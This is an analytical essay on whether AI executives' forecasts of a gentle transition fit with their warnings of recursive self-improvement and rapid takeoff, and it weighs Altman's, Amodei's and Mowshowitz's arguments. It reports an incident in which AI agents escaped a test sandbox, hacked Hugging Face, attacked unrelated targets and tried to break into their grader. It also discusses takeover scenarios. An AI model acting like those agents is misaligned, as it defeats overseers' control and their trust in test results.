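# AI leaders' claims of a gradual transition and their warnings of rapid takeoff: whether both can be true

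## The two kinds of statement, and how to tell whether they conflict

The people who run the leading AI companies make two kinds of public statement about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Often the same person makes both. Some are reassurances that the change will come gradually and that those who live through it will find it manageable. Others are warnings that AI may soon improve itself faster than anyone can follow, eliminate a large share of office jobs, or even cause human extinction.

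Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, ended his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the hope that the world would pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he considered what would happen if developers left all the work of improving AI to AI itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people in that case was "not super-high".

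Altman doesn't present these as rival views. "We are the pragmatic centrists," he told a summit of technology ministers in September 2026, rejecting both blind optimism and "doomerism", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, also rejects doomerism in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he uses the word for the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Yet in the same essay he calls the period ahead "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". So each man believes he holds a single position with a hopeful side and a fearful side. Their belief doesn't settle whether the position is consistent, because people are poor judges of their own consistency and both men have a company to run. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asked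 in September 2026 what it means to warn that a technology could become catastrophic while competing to make it more powerful.

### The speakers

Altman co-founded OpenAI and gives interviews constantly, so he has made more statements to compare than anyone else. He describes himself as a natural-born tech accelerationist, meaning that his instinct is for technology to move faster. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called his recent support for a cap on AI a regretful conclusion.

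Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he began as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine, and was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. He sets out his views mostly in long essays, so his caveats are easier to find than Altman's.

The record on Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is thinner, and some of it is second-hand. On the December podcast, for instance, the investor Ben Horowitz recalled Hassabis telling him in a private conversation that DeepMind had thought of self-improving AI first, then stepped back from it because its existing methods were already producing so much of value. Horowitz's account appears in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the podcast.

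### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Speakers set the threshold at different levels or don't specify one. In 2025, Altman wrote of the world having "something close to AGI" without explaining what would count as AGI. Amodei tends to write "powerful AI" instead.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", as quoted in the forum post *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*. Any vagueness in the term AGI carries over to this definition, which also sets no upper limit on capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people,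 which makes sense only if superintelligence comes in degrees. Someone could therefore expect a calm transition through the lower degrees and still fear the higher ones.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all intellectual activities would therefore design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

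Current usage is looser, which causes much confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and says this has already begun across the industry. People still direct that work. "Full" RSI means the loop runs without them; Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for systems capable of "fully building their own successors". In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research literature, Wen (2026) sets a stricter technical standard, under which repeatedly optimizing a system isn't enough unless a gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce the next one. Wen concludes that, by this standard, existing studies show some systems getting better at improving themselves in limited settings but don't yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. "RSI has started" and "RSI would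 be dangerous" may therefore refer to quite different things, even when the same person says both.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years. When Altman declared in 2025 that the takeoff had started, he did not commit to a particular speed. Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, citing limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.

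Stanciuc describes the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. There is no agreed threshold for it. Altman uses the word for a process that is gradual when seen from inside, and he isn't strict about when the process begins. In July 2026, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a YouTube interview, he said that humanity was already in the singularity, which he described as a continuous exponential curve with no single point of ignition. In December he said that we are "on the eve of the singularity". He probably doesn't use the word for a datable event, so the difference between the two statements matters little, even though they conflict if read literally.

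Diffusion is the spread of a technology into firms, jobs and habits, as distinct from its invention. A model can exist for years before most offices change anything because of it. In the headline of 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of a long interview from that August, Altman admits he misjudged several things and says that AI is not changing the world that fast. He could say so without lowering his estimate of what the models can do.

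### A test for conflict

Two forecasts conflict only if they concern the same thing, the same years and the same conditions, and the speaker gives them probabilities that cannot both be right. Otherwise, they may sound opposed but both be true.

Each forecast is usually about what AI can do, what happens to the economy, or how daily life feels. One of these can change a lot while another changes little. In the 2025 essay, Altman wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different from today, referring to families, games and swimming in lakes. In the next paragraph, he wrote that they are likely to be wildly different, referring to how far intelligence can go.

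A quotation taken out of context can easily lose its time frame. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the same essay, he worries that a misaligned swarm of AI agents, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If that happened in 2027 and the world got through it, the cures could still arrive by 2036.

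Whether the two kinds of statement conflict depends most on the conditions attached to them, which are also what listeners forget most easily. In December 2026 Altman compared the coming change to the Renaissance, which he thinks would be a more humane experience than the Industrial Revolution, but 凤凰网 reports that he prefaced this with "if all goes well". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) similarly describes widespread flourishing and then adds that "this outcome is not guaranteed". Amodei goes further and makes nearly all of his forecasts conditional. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of cosmic dice, and that it can be very small if they make the right choices.

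A conditional forecast can also be uninformative. "It will go well if the companies coordinate" is reassuring only to the extent that the speaker expects them to coordinate. To weigh such a forecast, readers need to know how likely the speaker thinks the condition is, which speakers seldom state.

If two outcomes exclude each other, the probabilities a person gives them can add up to at most 100%. Someone can consistently give a smooth transition an 80% chance and catastrophe a 15% chance, with the remainder for something in between, but cannot give them 80% and 30%. In practice the speakers mostly use words like "probably", so a charge of contradiction has to hold for any reasonable reading of those words, which is hard to show. Consistency is easy to achieve, though, since a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% can truthfully tell one audience that things will probably be fine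 and another that the danger is grave.

### The test on Altman's two remarks

As quoted, Altman's two remarks don't conflict, because "May we scale smoothly" is a wish. People can hope for things they think are doubtful, and the remark doesn't state a probability to compare with "not super-high".

But the essay also makes a real forecast, that living through the change will "probably" feel "impressive but manageable", which is fairer to compare with the December remark. The two statements differ somewhat in subject, since something could go wrong for people, even badly wrong for some of them, in a world that most would still call manageable. They differ more in their conditions, because the December remark is about pushing the button on full RSI and the 2025 forecast doesn't assume this. Altman also wrote a few lines after the forecast that the safety problems need solving.

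Does that dissolve the contradiction? It depends on how likely Altman thinks full RSI is, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose "probably manageable" means at least 70%. Suppose also that the chance of a manageable outcome is 50% if full RSI goes ahead and 90% if it doesn't. (Altman has given none of these numbers; they are only there to show the structure.) If *r* is the probability that full RSI goes ahead, the overall chance of a manageable outcome is

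0.5*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*) = 0.9 − 0.4*r*

which is at least 0.7 only when *r* is 0.5 or less. So on these numbers Altman can hold both views as long as he thinks full RSI is no more likely than not. If he thought it 80% likely, the overall chance would fall to 58%, and "probably manageable" would be a stretch. If he thought full RSI the only road to superintelligence, the chance would be 50% and the two statements really would collide. Both he and Amodei now want limits on full RSI, which in these terms is an attempt to push *r* down. It also suggests that neither thinks *r* is comfortably low already.

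The dates raise a separate difficulty that is harder to resolve. Altman's 2025 forecast reached into the 2030s. On the December podcast, he said that in 2020 one could still roughly foresee 2025, but that he now cannot make a confident judgment about 2029. Someone could have no idea what will be invented by 2029 and still be fairly sure that people will cope, since coping depends more on people than on inventions, but this is harder if they also doubt whether people will remain in control. Either Altman was less confident in 2025 than "probably" suggests, or he has become less confident since.

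### Five possible verdicts

For any pair of statements, then, the possible findings are these:

- The statements describe different things, such as the abilities of AI models and the feel of ordinary life.
- The reassurance is conditional, and the warning describes what happens if the condition fails.
- The speaker changed their mind between the two statements.
- The emphasis follows the audience: the speaker believes both statements and stresses whichever suits the listeners.
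- The statements contradict each other.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same pair of statements, and they call for different evidence. After a change of mind, the older view should fade from everything the speaker says, to any audience. Sometimes the speaker admits the change, as Amodei did in September 2026 when he wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense to him in 2023 and that the events of the past few months had convinced him it was now necessary. If the emphasis depends on the audience, the hopeful and fearful statements fall in the same weeks but are made to different listeners. A finding of contradiction needs the most support, because the more charitable readings have to be ruled out first, and that is very hard when the speaker avoids numbers and dates.

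## The case that the transition will feel gradual

The fullest version of the gradual-transition claim is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay on his personal blog. He expects progress to keep accelerating and writes about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month, but he thinks the experience of it will be gentle. He gives several reasons, some much better than others.

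### The arguments of the essay

By mid-2025, hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day and Altman thought superintelligence was close, yet he observed that the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Robots weren't walking the streets, and people still died of disease. Most of his essay is about why the world might keep changing more slowly than AI's capabilities.

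One reason is that people quickly get used to what AI can do. During the singularity, Altman writes, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel, and those amazed by a medical diagnosis soon ask when it will find cures.

The past year in mathematics suggests that amazement at AI wears off quickly. 凤凰网 reports that Altman said on the December 2026 podcast that some people already treat the models' mathematical results as only to be expected, though hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had expected them at the start of the year. But this is a change in attitude, and people can stop being amazed by something that is still wrecking their plans, just as they can get used to air raids.

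Altman next argues that progress is exponential, with each period multiplying the last by the same factor, so it always looks steep ahead and flat behind. He asks readers to imagine hearing in 2020 that something close to AGI would exist by 2025. It would have sounded wild, yet those five years felt ordinary to most people. He made a similar point that August in an interview, *Sam Altman shows me GPT 5 and what's next*, where he said that no technology had ever improved so much so fast and that people were "adjusting step by step".

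The evidence here is thin because it covers only one five-year period, during which AI was worse than people at most work. Altman also doesn't consistently say that the past looks flat. Sanders quotes his prediction in December that people looking back in only 20 or 30 years "will not believe how bad we have it". The two remarks are consistent if the change is invisible from month to month but astonishing over a generation. He probably means this, which is a weaker claim than "flat".

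Altman thinks the things people care about most, such as families and lakes, will survive, because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He bases his hopes for work on this too. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, games that well-fed people play to entertain themselves. He hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. In August 2026 he was still making similar predictions, saying that people would want more authentic, non-technological experiences and would care more about things like sports teams, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

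The last argument is that society will adapt in small steps. Altman doubts that it will adopt a new social contract all at once. He expects it to try new policies as it gets richer, and says that in a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big". He cites the way jobs changed after the industrial revolution as a precedent.

### What the essay concedes

Altman's predictions are less reassuring than the title suggests. He expects "wildly different" 2030s and "very hard parts", including "whole classes of jobs going away". He warns that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm, and that "some things will go really wrong" even if society handles superintelligence well.

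He also describes several feedback loops that would speed up progress. AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a larval version of recursive self-improvement. Investment in data centers pays for more data centers. And if the first million humanoid robots could run the whole supply chain, from mining to staffing the factories, they could build more robots and chip plants. He suggests that by 2035 the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonize space the next.

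It's hard to see how that last step happens "bit by bit", the phrase Altman uses for the singularity a few lines later. The best way to read the essay as consistent is to take "gentle" narrowly. Altman allows that events may be enormous and that some people will have a very bad time, but he claims that a typical person, on a typical day, will mostly feel able to cope. Readers who think he predicts that nothing much will happen have misread him, although his title and his closing hope that it all goes "uneventfully" make that an easy mistake.

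### From AGI to superintelligence

Before he claimed that superintelligence would be gentle, Altman said so of AGI. In November 2024, on the podcast *20VC*, he pictured the world five years on: "People are like, man, the AGI moment came and went." Technology would be improving at a crazy pace by then, he said, and society would have changed "surprisingly little". His comparison was the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge can't tell from conversation that it isn't a person. Five years earlier, people would have said computers weren't going to pass it. Computers did, and life went on. ("Whooshing by", in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, is the reporter's phrase for what happened to the test. Altman used it himself a year later.)

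A month later, Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin before a live audience in New York, which The New York Times released as *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). He said that AGI would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". He expected the world to go on in mostly the same way, with things growing faster, followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

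How reassuring this is depends on what counts as AGI. Alex Heath, who covered the event for The Verge, took the remarks as an attempt to lower expectations, in a story headlined *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024). The prediction that AGI will barely matter is extraordinary if AGI means a machine that can do anything a human brain can do, as the Times defines it, but nearly trivial if it means a very good chatbot. Altman more or less admitted the problem on another podcast in late 2025, when he said "AGI kinda went whooshing by" and conceded that the field had never defined the term. He then said, "It didn't change the world that much," but took back much of that claim by adding, "or it will in the long term."

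In his New York remarks, Altman also placed the danger later than OpenAI had. In 2023 the company had written that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", a passage that Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* quoted alongside his new remarks. Altman now said that many of those safety concerns don't come at the AGI moment, though he didn't say they had gone away. So in 2024 he was calm about AGI but worried about what came later, which is a coherent position. Six months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he was calm about superintelligence too, but the evidence he offered was still about the period leading up to it.

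Altman has never said how long the "long continuation" will be. He had written earlier that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is about five and a half years for two thousand days and a little over eight for three thousand. He has also proposed a demanding standard for when it ends. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying that a system might count as superintelligent when it can do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person can, even a person helped by AI. But by August 2026, less than a year after he had proposed agreeing that AGI was behind us, he was saying that the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and about to pass them, so the continuation may turn out to be fairly short.

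### The inertia argument

In that August interview, with the podcaster David Senra, Altman said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected much more disruption very quickly, "with the software business up for grabs right away" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). That didn't happen, he said, because "the economy just has so much inertia" and changing behavior is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He remembered driving past a Blockbuster video store on the way to school, and people still going there after Netflix had begun posting out DVDs.

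Sam Altman calls society's inertia and its skepticism of rapid change "probably a good feature" in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* quotes at length a passage in which he said that inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower", though it also meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Earlier, in May, he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he was "delighted to be wrong" because AI had not yet removed as many white-collar jobs as he had feared, according to Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*.

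This argument is better than most in the essay because it includes a mechanism. A new capability reaches daily life only when somebody changes a habit or a supplier, and people do that at roughly the speed they always have. Altman says that he himself has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open, because part of him believes that this is what work is.

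According to Convergence India's loose paraphrase of the December 2024 interview, he was already saying that society has more inertia than people think. If the paraphrase is accurate, he had mostly given up his forecast by the end of 2024 but did not disown it until 2026.

The argument fits badly with the essay, though. In 2025 Altman expected people to "assimilate new tools quickly" and called society resilient, creative and quick to adapt. In 2026 he expected the change to be smooth because people adapt slowly. Both can be partly true, since trying a tool is easier than reorganizing one's work around it. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users two years after its release, according to figures Altman gave in New York and the Marketing AI Institute reported, and many of them presumably went on doing their jobs much as before. But a transition that feels gentle because people keep up with the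 change is different from one that feels gentle because the change hasn't reached them yet and may be building up.

A remark from the same interview makes the second possibility more worrying. The Next Web reports that Altman said AI has all the technological pieces but hasn't had its "iPhone moment", the product that completely changes how people deal with technology, and that this is "mostly a product failure". A company can fix a product failure. Smartphones existed for years before the iPhone, but most people ignored them until Apple released it. If a missing product explains much of AI's delay, the delay could end rather abruptly. Altman is grateful for the delay, but OpenAI is trying hard to end it. The company has merged ChatGPT and Codex, and Altman wants a single interface.

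Inertia also acts mainly on customers and employees, and it may not slow research that AI does inside a laboratory. But there is a little evidence that it affects laboratories too. In October 2025, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman why OpenAI wasn't prioritizing one possible use of AI within the company. Altman answered, "People get stuck in their own ways of doing things," and added that it takes a lot of energy to start a big new thing when so much else is going well.

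Gizmodo calls Altman's remarks about inertia a disguised sales pitch and links them to *The Gentle Singularity*, which it summarizes as an argument that superintelligence will emerge slowly. That summary is inaccurate, because Altman expected superintelligence to come quickly but feel gradual. Gizmodo's suspicion about his motives is harder to dismiss. According to The Next Web, he didn't say how far out the timelines now are or which of OpenAI's own forecasts he considers wrong, and without those details, admitting error carries little risk for him.

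### What Altman means by "singularity"

Altman has changed his account of whether the singularity has arrived. In June 2025 he wrote that "we are past the event horizon". The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in, so the metaphor implies that humanity is irreversibly headed for the singularity but has not reached it. On the podcast *Relentless* on July 25, 2026, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." In December he again described it as still to come.

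The July remark drew the most attention, partly because of its timing. Days before the episode came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to help pass the test. Most people would not describe that as uneventful scaling. Altman said on the podcast that the singularity would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took "singularity" to mean a threshold at which the technology can improve itself.

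Others thought Altman was misusing the term "singularity." *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) rejects his claim outright. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares his usage with that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the term in 2005. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans to merge with computers around 2045, and in his account the singularity is an unmistakable break. Altman's version starts while people are still in charge and life still looks normal, so almost any new capability could be a sign of it. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself before using the word. The models that hacked Hugging Face did not meet that standard, because they were finishing a task that people had set and OpenAI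 could still shut them down.

In the December podcast, Altman doesn't keep to one meaning of "singularity" even within an hour. He says that we are on the eve of it. Stanciuc also quotes him asking, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?", before he talks about AI that can already make discoveries at an incredible rate. By 凤凰网's account, he then says that the strangest thing about living through it so far is how odd time has come to feel, more than any other single change in his life. He seems to have at least two things in mind: a long acceleration that is already under way, and a threshold just ahead, past which AI invents what nobody could have invented before.

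The ambiguity matters a good deal for the argument from experience. If the singularity has been going on since 2025, the calm of those months is evidence of what a singularity feels like, but if it is only about to start, we can learn little from that calm about what it will feel like.

### Mowshowitz's objections

A few of these doubts date from the essay's first appearance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing it and then took it apart passage by passage. (Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and thinks that the default outcome of building superintelligence is a bad one.)

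He has two explanations for why the world still looked normal in 2025: it was the "calm before the storm", or it was simply how exponentials work. He points out that even when people are close to building something, the world doesn't get weird until they have built it. He thinks people who seem used to AI have mostly found ways to ignore it. They are busy, so they take the easiest uses and don't notice how much is left. He didn't have time himself to work out everything the latest models could do.

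That last point is the same inertia argument Altman made to Senra a year later, but Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from it. The unused capability remains available for someone to use, perhaps a scammer or a competitor.

He is scathing about the line on families and lakes. People did all those things in 1000 BCE, and probably in 100,000 BCE, so he says predicting that they still will is "essentially asserting that people in the 2030s will be alive". The sentence is weak and his criticism of it is fair, but he misses its underlying idea, that much of what people value doesn't depend on technology.

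He objects mainly to the appeal to history. In every earlier transition, people made tools that made them more capable, so there was new work for them to do. Superintelligence as Altman describes it would be better than people at the new work as well as the old, so it isn't a tool in that sense. People can adapt to almost anything, but not to something that kills them, takes away what they live on, or outdoes them at everything.

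Mowshowitz cites chess, where for a while a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. He expects the same elsewhere, so he doesn't believe in the slow "merge" of people and machines that Altman foresees.

However, chess also supports Altman's view, because people still want to watch two humans play even though humans are useless for finding the best move. Mowshowitz grants an exception for things that don't count unless a human does them, and Altman's hopes for work rest on that same exception. They disagree here largely about how big the exception is, though neither tries to estimate it. If it covers care, teaching, sport, worship and a good share of ordinary commerce, Altman's future of odd but satisfying jobs is conceivable.

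Mowshowitz's argument on safety is much stronger than Altman's. Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI acts on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz replies that this is a goal without a method, and that its parts conflict. If every AI serves what people want collectively, it's unclear how much freedom an individual user has, or who decides. Altman leaves such questions for society to discuss, but Mowshowitz thinks the right answers to them are "the only way such a singularity can stay gentle, or end well".

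The best defense of Altman concedes the point about safety, since his essay does make solving it a condition, and rests the remaining claims on what has happened since. The absence of a rupture so far is some evidence for a gradual transition, though Mowshowitz holds that it "doesn't bear on the question at all". Between June 2025 and December 2026 the models improved enormously. Altman had predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, which Mowshowitz called bold, and by the end of that year they were producing new mathematics. If daily life became stranger in step with capability, those eighteen months should have felt much stranger to most people than Altman's account of inertia suggests they did. So the lag between what AI can do and how people live is real, and it has lasted through larger gains in capability than it had by June 2025.

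But this lag exists because people have to choose to use AI. Mowshowitz's storm begins when AI no longer needs their cooperation. On living through the singularity and finding it manageable, he writes, "There's nothing to manage, your services are no longer required." Eighteen calm months in which people didn't change their habits therefore provide very little evidence about that stage.

### What would prove the claim wrong

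Altman's wording makes the claim hard to test. Part of it can be judged only "when we look back in a few decades". He is also forecasting how the transition will feel to people who live through it, so if nobody survived, nobody could say he was wrong. Still, the claim has consequences that people could check sooner.

If habituation works as Altman describes, people who use AI heavily should find each of its new abilities ordinary within months and not feel increasingly lost. Surveys could track this among scientists and programmers, who use new models first. Altman is unusually close to the work, and his remark about time feeling odd is slight evidence against his view.

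If society adapts in small steps, whole classes of jobs should shrink over years, leaving time for new work and new policies to appear. A collapse of office employment within a year or so would refute this, even if the economy were growing fast. Altman gives no figure for how fast a change would be too fast for society to adapt. The inertia argument is narrower. It implies that use will keep trailing capability even after someone builds the product AI has been missing. If such a product comes out and most firms reorganize around it within two years, that would show that inertia never did much to slow adoption.

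The "long continuation" can also be tested, now that Altman has placed AGI in the past and defined superintelligence. If a system met his definition in 2027 by running a large laboratory better than any person could with AI assistance, superintelligence would have arrived about two years after he proposed calling AGI done, a gap few people would call long.

Calling the transition "manageable" also implies that someone is managing it. In December Altman said he wanted a limit on how far models get ahead of people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". By that standard, the transition would not be manageable if people could no longer understand what AI systems were doing or stop them, even if daily life still felt pleasant and ordinary.

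## The warnings of self-improving AI

Amodei first used his best-known image of dangerous AI to express hope. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that it would greatly advance medicine. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the definition word for word and asked what such a country might do to everyone else.

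### The country of geniuses

Amodei's definition describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

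A company could run millions of copies of a model at once on the computers that trained it. Amodei based that number on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Each copy would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so it could do a year of a person's work in between four days and five weeks. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

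Amodei adds that the geniuses may have to wait for the physical world, and his 2024 forecast allowed for this. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes his prediction that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is only about a tenfold speed-up from millions of geniuses who each think up to 100 times faster than people, because cell growth and clinical trials take time. In December 2026, Altman similarly conceded, as Sanders reports, that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology while experiments are slow and data is limited.

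AI research has fewer limits of this kind. Its experiments run on computers, though the large ones take weeks and use scarce chips. The geniuses might therefore speed up AI much more than they speed up medicine.

In the January essay, Amodei asks readers to suppose that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a competent security official would probably tell the head of state that this was the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever", according to extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He writes that the new country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, a line also quoted in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It might also serve someone who already wanted to do harm, or stay peaceful and still cause mass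 unemployment. The misuse that worries Amodei most is biological, because an attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against. He also lists AI companies themselves as a danger, and admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of one.

All this describes what such a country could do. Amodei says he doesn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines.

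### One or two years from a successor

In the essay, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code in January, and so was speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thought this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself. He was in a good position to report that the loop had started, but the date is a guess, which he hedged with "may."

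The guess rests largely on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this trend. He sees "a smooth, unyielding increase" in ability, even as the public alternates between thinking that AI has stopped improving and thinking that some breakthrough will change everything. If the increase continues, which he says isn't certain, he thinks AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

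Altman finds this kind of smoothness comforting, but Amodei doesn't. He told Bloomberg at Davos that month that an exponential seems to go very slowly, then speeds up a little, "and then it just zooms past you". He thought the world was "on the precipice".

The two men are describing the same curve, and both are right. An exponential has no point where it takes off, so it looks much the same from any point along it, as Altman says. But people also notice when it passes a fixed level, such as their own ability. Suppose AI is at an eighth of the human level on some measure that doubles every six months. It will match people in 18 months and reach eight times their level 18 months later. The growth rate stays constant throughout those three years, but people whose jobs depend on being better than AI go from well ahead of it to well behind.

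In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI able to design its own successor isn't here yet and "is not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders, made a more definite forecast in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). He put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its successor with no human involved. He called this a reluctant view and wrote, "I don't know how to wrap my head around it."

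Mowshowitz usually worries more than Amodei does, but he expected slower progress. In *On the adolescence of technology*, he gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He noted that Amodei had written only that it "could" arrive by then, not that it probably would, but he feared that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere.

He mainly objects that the forecast stops too early. Amodei discusses the dangers of AI at the level of geniuses as if progress would more or less end there, when a country of geniuses could obviously work on better AI. Some readers of the post weren't sure that it would. One argued that an AI clearly smarter than people would see a still smarter one as a danger to itself, and so would put off full self-improvement until it had solved the alignment problem. Another replied that companies will probably get a superhuman researcher by rewarding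 a model for doing research, and that research would then be its main drive. Nobody can settle this yet, but the second reader's argument is at least based on how companies train their models.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In January, Amodei still rejected any substantial slowdown. He argued that other companies would build the technology nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy held back. He also saw "a decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but said this would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had at the time.

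By June, Amodei was worrying about the speed of government. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI had gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. That summer, Altman was calling society's slowness a good feature because it cushions people against the technology. The two were talking about different kinds of slowness. Office workers may benefit if their employers take years to reorganize around AI, but nobody is helped when a legislature takes years to notice a dangerous model.

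In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei decided that he had the evidence. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. (METR, an independent evaluator, later quantified this for Anthropic's models.) He thought that unchecked self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

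The other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

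Amodei treats the incident as a turning point because he thinks the agents did little damage only because they weren't very capable, and that a more capable swarm with similar faults could be catastrophic. This assumes that developers won't correct the faults as fast as they add capability. The assumption would be weak if only one company had ever had the problem, but Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

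His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. The model is bank supervision, where regulators sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
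- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify one.

Amodei also argues that slowing down to make the models of 2023 safe would have taught researchers little, because those models could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of information about how AI goes wrong. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

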